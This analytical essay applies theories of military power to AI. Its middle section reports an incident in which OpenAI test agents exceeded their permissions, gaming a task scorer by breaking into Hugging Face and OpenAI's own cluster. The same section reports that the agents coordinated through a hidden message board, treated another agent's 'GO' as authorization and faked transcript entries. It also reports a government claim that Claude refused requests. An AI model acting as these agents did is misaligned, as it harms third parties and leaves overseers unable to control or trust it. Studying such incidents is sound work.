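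Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven in the army's XVIII Airborne Corps could do targeting work that had occupied about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison overstates Maven's advantage because it compares exercises with a real war. Still, Maven does not fit neatly into Horowitz's division between image recognition and battle management. He expected battle management tools to depend on secret military research, but a commercial company built Maven from software much like what it sells to businesses. The military data that goes into Maven may be the hardest part for rivals to copy.

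In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini models. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this growth took six months. The article describes the 1.5 million as daily users. That number is more likely a running total, as is the figure of almost 1.7 million from early July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a clearer measure from September. Those 2 million users were roughly two-thirds of the department's approximately 3 million soldiers, civilians and contractors.

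This is much faster than the US Navy's adoption of radio, but a clerk can use a chatbot without anyone else having to change how they work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one typical use. In his later essay, Horowitz expected most military uses of AI to be in logistics, personnel and other work far from the fighting, and the user numbers support his prediction. GenAI.mil had about a hundred times as many users in one week as Maven had in total a year earlier.

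Reorganizing work around AI is slower than giving people access to it. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force the Pentagon has set up to fit AI into the routines of particular units, including the XVIII Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division. The number of units whose routines have changed would be a better measure of adoption than the number of people who have logged in.

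Its spending on autonomous weapons shows that the United States still has far to go. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy, mostly for uncrewed vehicles, out of a defence budget of about $1 trillion. It has also begun to buy drones from Ukraine, including 1,320 FPV drones from the company F-Drones. Ukrainian industry, at 20,000 drones a day, could make that many in less than two hours. The United States pioneered the armed drone, but its army now imports a cheaper kind from a country with a small fraction of its income, much as British carrier crews once learned their procedures from the Americans.

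### A supplier with conditions

Ding and Dafoe's industrial dependency hypothesis holds that a military benefits from the civilian industry it can draw on. For years, people in Washington worried that AI companies would find the Pentagon too burdensome to work with. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such firms. These decision-makers found the department attractive as a customer despite its contract law, which Bowne ranked among the largest obstacles. Anthropic had already signed a contract with the Pentagon when a dispute began between them in February 2026 over who decides what the military may do with a model.

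Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The armed forces already had Claude on classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) relays a report that the armed forces had used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws, barring the company's products from defence contracts.

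Anthropic challenged both decisions. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the one based on a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision, two to one. The law it applied covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that a supplier can pose a risk without being hostile.

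The majority reasoned partly that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The government cited an instance in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Department of War feared people might die if the model refused requests during an operation. The court found this fear reasonable, although Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

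The case shows a limit to the assumption that a state commands its industrial base. The government could shut Anthropic out of defence work, but it did not obtain Claude on the terms it wanted. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, but it is much less certain that the act could be used to make a company retrain a model.

The Pentagon and Anthropic could each withstand their dispute. The Pentagon had Gemini, so for office work it probably lost little beyond the cost of switching. Anthropic's $200 million contract was small beside the $81.3 billion that, according to Adevărul, the company raised when it listed its shares in November, though Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business. If one company's models were far ahead of all others, the Pentagon would lose much more by excluding it, and the company could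 demand more. The Pentagon's bargaining power therefore depends on rival companies' models remaining similarly capable, which would also limit any first-mover advantage.

The ruling may change how other suppliers behave. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the law against any domestic provider whose restrictions conflict with military needs. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in asking the full court to rehear the case, argued that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Some companies may drop their restrictions, and others may avoid defence work. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the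 full court to grant one.

### Judgment and data

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay offered a useful way to think about this dispute four years before it began. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argued that machine learning makes prediction easier. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as what an object in a photograph is. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgment about what matters, and both become more valuable as prediction gets easier.

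In the standard formula for a rational choice, a commander with data $d$ picks the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_s p(s\mid d)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $p(s\mid d)$ is the probability of each possible situation $s$, which AI can help estimate, and $u(a,s)$ is how good or bad the action $a$ would be in that situation, which somebody has to judge. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a truck carries ammunition and a 20% chance that it carries refugees. A strike is justified only if killing the refugees would be less than four times as bad as destroying the ammunition would be good. A better model might raise the probability of ammunition to 95%, and the threshold to 19 times, but it can't determine how bad killing the refugees would be relative to the benefit of destroying the ammunition.

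Goldfarb and Lindsay concluded that AI would do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much administrative work, and worst in strategy, where wars are few and people disagree about aims. They expected forces that adopt AI to become more complex, with more people managing data and reviewing decisions, and enemies to attack both kinds of work. The early spread of GenAI.mil in offices fits these predictions well. Maven also fits if Probasco's figures are even roughly right, because each of the 20 people has about a hundred times as many targets to consider as before.

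Data have become valuable, as expected, though the richest military does not always benefit most. Horowitz thought decades of war would give the United States the best data for training military algorithms. Ukraine now has more recent data on drone warfare, and the Kyiv Independent reports that Britain has signed a deal for battlefield data to help develop swarms of AI drones.

AI agents make it harder to separate prediction from judgment. When a model only labels trucks, an officer decides what to do about them. But an agent planning the resupply of three battalions with enough fuel for two has to decide which one waits. Its instructions may not cover the case, and an officer who reads only the finished plan may not notice that there was a choice. Human judgment is still necessary, but more of it has to come earlier, from the people who write the agent's instructions and train the model.

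AI agents may learn judgment about routine supply by studying how good officers decide, because there are thousands of past decisions to learn from. This is less likely to work for a decision to start a war, because there are few examples and the officers and politicians involved often disagreed. An agent could imitate one side, but someone would still have to choose which one.

The Anthropic case was a dispute about this kind of judgment. Anthropic had written some of its views about acceptable uses into its contract, and the court thought that Anthropic's training of the model could also constrain what the military did. The Pentagon wanted to make those choices itself. Goldfarb and Lindsay had expected enemies to target each other's judgment, but this dispute was between a government and its supplier.

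### Where each scenario holds

For cheap drones, the evidence clearly favours the scenario in which technology spreads quickly and narrows gaps. The parts are commercial, a poor country became a leading producer within a few years, its main enemy caught up, and criminal groups learned to use similar weapons. Organization still mattered, because Ukraine gained more from its drones after it built a military branch and a market around them, but Russia could copy much of that too. China could still constrain one side by withholding parts.

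Frontier models fit the other scenario better, more because of cost than secrecy. They are commercial products, but training them takes so much computing that only a few companies can afford it. The resulting American lead over China is only months, and Chinese military procurement notices from 2025 name DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. An army that needs only last year's capability can get it almost free. The leading states have an advantage only in tasks where the newest models are much better than those a few months older.

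In his later essay, Horowitz made an exception to his forecast that first movers would gain only limited advantages. He expected an algorithm that could write other algorithms, work in many domains and keep what it had learned to give its first owner a substantial lead. In 2018 he had thought it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead to make that lead last. His forecast covered narrow AI, meaning systems built for one job, such as a drone's guidance module. Frontier models already write software and work in many domains, although they still have trouble learning lasting new skills from daily use. They are close enough to his exception that the history of steel, railways and drones is a poor guide to how long a lead in them would last.

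## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and what the theories record

The theories applied to AI so far assume that whoever holds a frontier model decides what it does. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report that OpenAI released the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent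 six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information.

### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To learn what the models could do, OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

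Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898, and when agents later began discussing their tasks with one another, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from this group. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues call "highly persistent" and that OpenAI had never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

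On 8 July one agent found a place where it could leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents came to use this message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July another agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online, and by the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage, over 90% joined the attack.

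According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers, but within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the hidden answer to any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

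The missing check also casts doubt on earlier results. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its 898 tasks, or at least 269, are impossible to solve with the permitted flaw. Yet OpenAI's models had at some point answered all but 198 of the tasks. If the estimate is right, they had answered at least 71 by a forbidden route, and OpenAI had counted those answers as correct.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know who was responsible. Meanwhile other agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a cluster of its research computers. A security alert that day led OpenAI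 to investigate, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI could have known much sooner. Agents in training had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May, and one had reached the internet by 26 May. A team at the company noticed some of this at the time, but the people who handled an outage the agents caused on 4 July did not realize what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched the software on for these tests.

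### What it cost OpenAI

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) on the models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to another Axios article, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also locked away the research model, moved staff to security and safety work, and delayed its largest planned training run. It wrote that these steps came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

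In September, an agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). About a week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Each of these decisions was a response to agents exceeding their permissions, though the Hugging Face attack doesn't explain all of them.

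OpenAI chose to accept most of these losses. The agents did not stop it from training models, and a company that cared less about the risk could have carried on and looked more productive, at least for a while.

### Permission, third parties and the holder

When people say that an AI system has gone rogue, they may mean that it acted outside its permissions, harmed a third party, or turned on the people who run it. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

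The agents acted outside their permissions. Their instructions told them to use one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. In reasoning that investigators later read, many agents noted that Hugging Face was out of scope, and some noted that attacking it was unethical, which contradicts Fortune's statement that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization, though no other agent had the authority to give it. A few agents refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" about the others' activity.

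They also harmed third parties. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. The damage was small for the access they had. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the incident the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did what would be a serious felony for a human.

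The agents' behavior doesn't look much like turning on the holder, which would mean acting in order to weaken, deceive or escape OpenAI. They hurt the company by causing an outage and taking over a research cluster, but the reasoning that the investigators read kept returning to the score. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. His example of the most severe cases is an agent that proposed a malicious change to software under a misleading description. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents decided to wait, and one told the others that its login no longer worked.

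However, an agent that fools the scorer also misleads OpenAI about its own model, and the company uses the scorer's results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Agents developed a way to falsify the record of their actions as well. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators had, contain faked entries, though all the entries they found were small and obvious tests.

The investigation also has gaps. It covered events only up to 13 July, so Wijk and colleagues did not examine most of the agents' later move against OpenAI's own cluster, and the only account of what the agents wanted there is the company's. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They say they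 can't rule out that it misled them. The evidence therefore shows that the agents acted without authorization and harmed others, but it neither shows nor rules out that they turned on OpenAI.

### What each theory would record

A capability index would have counted these agents as a strength throughout. The model was as capable on 12 July, when it was inside Hugging Face's servers, as it had been on 7 July. If anything, the attack showed how skilled it was. Its measures would have changed only when the holder reacted.

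| Measure | When agents attack another company | When the holder withholds a model |
|---|---|---|
| Composite Index of National Capability | No change | Slight fall, if idle chips use less energy |
| GDP | Almost no change | Fall, if sales are lost |
| Beckley's measure | Almost no change | Larger proportional fall than GDP |
| Computing capacity and number of frontier models | No change | One model fewer |

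The United States would have counted as stronger on the last of these measures, which Clancy and Naugle proposed, if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model because it did not stay within its limits, so a country can score higher on this measure by deploying a model that its own developer doesn't trust.

Beckley wanted to deduct a state's liabilities from its resources, and the cost of supervising AI agents and repairing what they damage would fit naturally among those liabilities. But his formula doesn't deduct any of these liabilities directly.

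By the standards of adoption-capacity theory, OpenAI looks like an ideal adopter, because it has plenty of money, dates only from 2015 and spends heavily on experiments. The attack grew out of one of those experiments. OpenAI arguably lacked organizational capital, since one team saw the warning signs and the people handling the outage didn't understand them. But in the theory, an organization without enough of this capital fails to benefit from an innovation, as the Soviet navy did with carriers, whereas OpenAI's agents did so much damage because they were extremely effective.

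Under the industrial dependency hypothesis, both companies would count as part of the American industry that the armed forces draw on. The hypothesis has no variable for the damage that one part of that industry did to another, but it could cover the pause that followed. The Pentagon is one of OpenAI's customers, and when a supplier stops work on new models, its customers have to wait, rather as Russia had to do without foreign electrical parts after 1914.

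A leading-sector theorist would see a two-week delay at a leading firm, about 7% of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed the American frontier. That lead also depends on other American companies. Under Ding's diffusion theory, the attack would matter mainly if it made ordinary firms slower to use agents or made them hire more skilled people to supervise the agents. Developers get many of their models from Hugging Face, so lasting damage to it would also have slowed the spread of AI directly. But Ding looks for results in productivity, where effects like these could take years to appear.

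Power-transition theory does include a variable for aims, the challenger's dissatisfaction, but only a state can be a challenger, so the variable doesn't cover the aims of an AI system. The attack would have almost no visible effect on GDP. Even moving engineers from research to security would barely change the figure, because American statisticians value the software and research that a company produces for itself at roughly what they cost to produce.

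### What the authors set aside

Organski in 1958 and Gilpin in 1981 had no reason to write about AI agents, but Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe wrote about AI and knew that it might not behave as its holders intended.

Horowitz described Nick Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent system might take over the world, but limited his 2018 article to narrow AI. When he discussed the benefits of image recognition, he set aside "accidents, hacking, and other ways that systems could go awry". He imagined a Chinese military gaining an advantage in the Pacific through better battle-management algorithms, and added, "This assumes that these algorithms operate as they are designed to operate." He cited work on accidents with autonomous systems in his footnotes, so he set these problems aside deliberately. None of the three questions he drew from his theory is about whether the technology does what its holder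 wants.

The assumption affects his argument in two other passages. Horowitz suggests that autocracies will find military AI attractive because they don't trust their own people and could rely on algorithms instead. This makes sense only if the algorithm is more dependable than the soldier. He also mentions researchers who worry about algorithms that "break" when the stakes are high. He includes them in his section on how technology spreads because they publish their work, which makes it easier to copy. His account of who gains leaves out the danger they were studying.

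Ding and Dafoe come a little closer, calling autonomy "a distinctive characteristic of some AI systems" and asking readers to allow for it when applying the lessons of electricity. But none of their predictions about AI depends on autonomy. Ignorance can't explain this, since Dafoe was then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Their definition of military effectiveness doesn't specify that an armed force must keep control of its fighting power, a condition nobody needed to state for electricity.

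### Why there was no variable for it

None of these theories allows for the possibility that the technology an organization adopts might itself act. A focus on states can't fully explain this omission. Power-transition theory does treat states as the only actors, but Horowitz tested his theory on 233 violent groups, and Ding and Dafoe give companies a large role. Both accounts could easily include another kind of organization that adopts technology.

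Another reason is the assumption that successful adoption never makes the adopter weaker. This was already doubtful as a claim about relative power, since the Dreadnought gave Germany a chance to catch up with Britain. But Britain's loss came from the ships Germany could now build, and in none of the historical cases does an adopter lose power because of something the technology did on its own.

The choice of cases probably matters most. Motors, dyes, machine tools and aircraft carriers have no aims. They have hurt their owners, sometimes very badly, but none of them looks for a new way to do harm after someone fixes the fault. In early July OpenAI blocked a route the agents had used, rebuilt the system where they had left their messages and restarted its tests. By 8 July agents had found new routes and set up a new message board. A theory built on electricity gives no reason to expect this,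 whether or not an AI agent really wants anything.

Suicide bombing is a partial exception, because the weapon is a person, who may lose his nerve or go to the police. Horowitz counted recruiting and preparing bombers as organizational change, and a theorist could treat making AI agents dependable the same way. That would account for the effort of preventing disobedience but not for the consequences when prevention fails, because the outcome he measured was whether a group adopted the tactic.

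The measures of capability have the same gap. They count stocks, such as population, and yearly flows, such as GDP and steel production, and assume that the state can use them. The Composite Index makes one exception by counting only soldiers under the national government's command. It has no such condition for steel or energy, presumably because nobody had ever needed to ask whether a steelworks was under control. The proposal to count chips and frontier models has no such condition either, although people now need to ask whether frontier models are under control.

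### How far the omission is defensible

The limits Horowitz set on his theory were reasonable for the systems he had in mind. A guidance module in a drone does one job. If it fails, the drone misses and sometimes hits the wrong thing, but the module doesn't take control of other drones. His article still applies to most of the AI in Ukraine's drone war. Applying it to agents takes more care, because people have to drop his assumption that the algorithms work as designed and then check whether his conclusions still hold.

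A defender could also say that the theories already account for unreliability, because it slows adoption. Horowitz writes that senior officers' trust in a technology depends partly on whether it is predictable, and that operators will use narrow AI only if it is at least as effective or reliable as what they have. OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fit this well. But unreliability slows adoption only after the holder has noticed it. The security alert of 19 July came 68 days after the first known message from an agent in training, and Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. For most of those 68 days, anyone using the theories would have considered OpenAI a successful adopter.

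Booking the failures as lower effectiveness works in many cases too. Suppose an agent adds $c$ to its holder's power when it works and fails a fraction $q$ of the time. If a failure merely wastes the agent's effort, its average contribution is $(1-q)c$, which can shrink to zero but can't go below it. If each failure also costs the holder $L$, the average becomes

$$(1-q)\,c-qL$$

and this is negative once $L$ is more than $(1-q)/q$ times $c$. If the agent fails 1% of the time, the loss from a failure has to be over 99 times the usual gain before the holder would be better off without it. A clerk's chatbot will hardly ever do that much harm, so a small discount for unreliability is good enough. An agent that manages a classified network or the supply of a whole army might. Better safeguards lower $q$, and OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less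 likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. More capable agents with wider access raise $L$.

An average can also hide whether agents fail separately or together. If each of 1,000 agents fails on one day in a hundred and the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and a commander can plan around that. If the agents influence one another so strongly that they all fail at once, the commander loses none for 99 days and all 1,000 on the hundredth. Average effectiveness is 99% in both cases. The July attack was much closer to a joint failure, since agents took up goals from one another and nearly all of those on the board joined in quickly.

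No state has yet lost power because its AI systems acted against it, and the attack did not weaken the United States in any way that a rival is known to have used. Histories of 1914 therefore don't need to be revised to account for this possibility, but forecasts should still include it, because armed forces have only begun to give work to agents. Scholars have been writing theories about war between nuclear powers since the 1940s, though no two have ever fought a nuclear war. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last one. She may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI had another incident within a month.

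## The Wagner mutiny and theories of disobedient instruments

Rulers have often lost power to their own soldiers, and political scientists have detailed theories of how this happens. Those theories are about people, but parts of the reasoning would apply to any instrument that can act against its holder. The Wagner Group is a useful recent case because it was one of Russia's most effective forces until it mutinied.

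### A private army on the state's payroll

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a former convict who made his money in restaurants and catering, founded Wagner in 2014. It sent fighters first to eastern Ukraine and later to Syria, Libya and several other African countries. The Russian government denied any connection, so it could use force abroad without committing its army. Jack Watling explains in RUSI's *Wagner’s March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake* that most of Wagner's money and equipment came from the GRU, Russian military intelligence, whose officers also worked under cover in its units. Vladimir Putin admitted the connection only after the mutiny. According to the Lieber Institute's *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (2023), he said the state had maintained the entire group and paid it over 86 billion roubles, almost $1 billion, in the year to May 2023.

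The invasion of Ukraine made Wagner much more important. The army lost many men in 2022 and Putin put off calling up reservists, so the government let Prigozhin recruit in prisons by offering convicts their freedom. Modern Diplomacy's *How Putin's Coup-Proofing Measures Have Undermined Russia's War Effort in Ukraine* (2023) gives an estimate of 50,000 Wagner fighters, 40,000 of them convicts. Watling judged Wagner's units largely more capable than the regular army's. They led the long assault on Bakhmut, where Russia claimed victory in May 2023.

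By then Prigozhin was publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of denying him ammunition. In June the ministry ordered Wagner to sign a contract by 1 July placing it under the ministry's command. Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove north. Towson University reports that Wagner claimed to have come within 125 miles of Moscow. Wagner shot down several Russian aircraft on the way and killed at least 13 servicemen.

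Mikhail Komin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment three days later, was shocked that the armed forces had done almost nothing to stop the column. He thought Prigozhin had counted on sympathy from senior officers and might have been partly right to do so. On the evening of 24 June, Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, arranged a settlement and Wagner turned back. Russia's security service, the FSB, dropped the charges on 27 June, but Prigozhin died in August when his plane exploded.

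As with OpenAI's agents, a measure of strength would have given nearly the same result before and during the mutiny, because the men and weapons were the same. Even excluding Wagner from the Composite Index because it was outside the government's command would hardly have lowered Russia's score, since Wagner's 50,000 men were only a few per cent of the country's armed forces.

The mutiny's effect on Russian power was limited, because it lasted about a day and the front in Ukraine held. CNA's *Wartime Russian Civil Military Relations* (2025) concludes that hostility between the military hierarchy and irregular forces such as Wagner had destabilized the regime. Watling thinks Putin came out stronger in one respect, since no elite faction could be confident of surviving without him. Both may be right, because fear of a collapse can lead people to stick with their ruler.

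### When an agent obeys

*Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats relations between a government and its armed forces as a principal–agent problem. In economics, a principal is someone who gives a task, and an agent is anyone who carries it out for them. The problem arises when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal can't see everything the agent does. A president has this problem with a general, as a homeowner does with a builder, but the general also commands armed force.

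Feaver argues that armed forces don't obey automatically and that officers consider whether civilians will catch and punish them if they disobey. He calls obedience "working" and disobedience "shirking". A general can shirk by being lazy or by energetically pursuing his own policy. Civilians have to decide how closely to watch. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that they are likely to watch less closely when monitoring takes more resources.

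The calculation can be written very simply. If disobedience gains the agent $b$, the chance of detection and punishment is $p$, and the punishment would cost the agent $s$, the agent obeys when

$$p\,s\ge b$$

A government can therefore monitor its subordinates more closely, threaten heavier punishment, or choose people who share its goals and so gain little from disobeying. If a general would lose five times as much from punishment as he would gain from disobeying, the government needs at least a 20% chance of catching and punishing him to deter him.

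A president may not punish even open insubordination, because punishing a popular general can be very damaging politically. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare two American cases in which they see little doubt that the general was insubordinate. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War. Bill Clinton did not dismiss Colin Powell, who opposed his plan to let gay people serve openly, and accepted a compromise. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds each service's culture to the theory, which helps explain why many officers obey even when they could escape punishment.

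Prigozhin did not hide his actions especially well. GRU officers served with his units, and Western officials later said that the FSB discovered the plan two days in advance. Kremlin officials had discussed him and reportedly saw no risk of an armed revolt. They had the information but misjudged what he wanted and how far he would go.

The ministry's order also gave Prigozhin less reason to obey, because it threatened to take away his force and, with it, most of his power. Biberman points out in *The Putin-Prigozhin Game of Proxies* that the principal can be unreliable too, though scholars usually worry about the agent. Her main example is Bislan Gantamirov, a former mayor of Grozny whom Moscow released from prison in 1999 to help recapture the city. He led 800 fighters in the battle and came out a hero. The Kremlin then backed Akhmad Kadyrov, who was easier to control because he had less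 support among Chechens. Prigozhin had reason to expect similar treatment.

Biberman also distinguishes proxies who fight for immediate rewards from those who fight for a cause. Prigozhin seems to have had some of both motives, along with a desire to crush his rivals. She thinks he was hard to control partly because nobody could simply buy him off. To set $s$ high enough, a principal has to know what the agent would hate to lose.

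### Armies kept weak on purpose

Rulers who can't trust their generals often reorganize the armed forces to make a coup harder. In *Coup-proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. They relied on people with special loyalties, such as relatives or members of the same sect, set up several security agencies and encouraged expertise in the regular army. They also built a second army alongside the regular one and spent heavily on it. Quinlivan found that diverting resources this way reduced the state's military power.

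Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) explains how measures to prevent coups weaken an army in battle. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones. He limits large exercises, because an army practising to seize a city looks much like one preparing to seize the capital. He makes commanders ask permission for small decisions and stops them talking freely to one another. His army then can't respond quickly or coordinate its tanks, infantry and artillery. After Iraq lost the Faw peninsula to Iran in 1986, Saddam Hussein relaxed these restrictions for some units and let them train properly. They retook Faw in April 1988 in less than two days.

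Under theories of national capability, the Iraqi army of 1985 would count as a poor adopter of modern warfare. By Talmadge's account, Saddam was getting part of what he wanted, an army too clumsy to overthrow him. This also made the army weak in battle, which he tolerated less once he feared Iran more than his own officers.

Coup-proofing seems to work up to a point. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, cites several studies that find fewer coups where rulers set mutually suspicious forces against one another. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that it gives a ruler more time but leaves the overall risk high. These findings are compatible because even a low yearly risk adds up over a long rule. A ruler with a 10% yearly risk of a coup has about a 47% chance of suffering one within six years. If coup-proofing cuts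 the yearly risk to 2% and he stays for thirty years, his chance is about 45%.

Another difficulty is that a parallel force can itself rebel, as Wagner did. Modern Diplomacy describes mercenaries outside the army's chain of command as part of Putin's coup-proofing. Lassila and Zavadskaya (2023) argue in *Russia after the Wagner mutiny* that the factors that had protected his regime turned out to be weaknesses, and that removing Prigozhin only moved the problem elsewhere. In Watling's view, the Kremlin was trying to build a force that was ideologically motivated, technically competent and politically apathetic, but could get only two of the three; Wagner had motivation and competence, but not apathy.

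### Accidents that nobody intends

An instrument can also harm its holder without anyone wanting it to. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) opens with a person who misses a job interview because the coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside the house, the neighbour's car won't start and the bus drivers are on strike. Each problem is small and has a backup, but together they defeat all the backups. Perrow thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are so closely connected that trouble spreads before anyone can understand it.

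The American missile warning system had an accident of this kind in 1979. Data from a training tape entered the live computers while a circuit in a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that wasn't happening. People checked the warning and stopped the preparations in time. Such checks were common. Kempkey and colleagues cite over 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks between 1977 and 1985, of which 1,152, about one in 17, went on to a second stage.

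More optimistic scholars argue that some organizations, such as the US Navy with its nuclear-powered ships, run dangerous technology safely for decades by deferring to experienced operators and learning from small failures. Scott Sagan tested both views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The absence of accidental nuclear war favoured the optimists, but he found many more close calls than they would have expected and sided largely with Perrow.

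Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that both sides of this debate focus too late in a system's life, on how armed forces run it, when contractors made the important choices years before. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock had drifted by a third of a second. The missile travelled over half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched in the wrong place. Specialists had already written a correction for the error, but they hadn't hurried to install it because they assumed that nobody would run the system for so long without restarting it.

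Ding's remedy is to involve users early in the software's design, since one study of aviation accidents attributed 70–90% of safety decisions to the concept stage. He expects the lesson to hold for military AI. His theory of how technology makes nations powerful doesn't include these accidents, although both involve the same computers.

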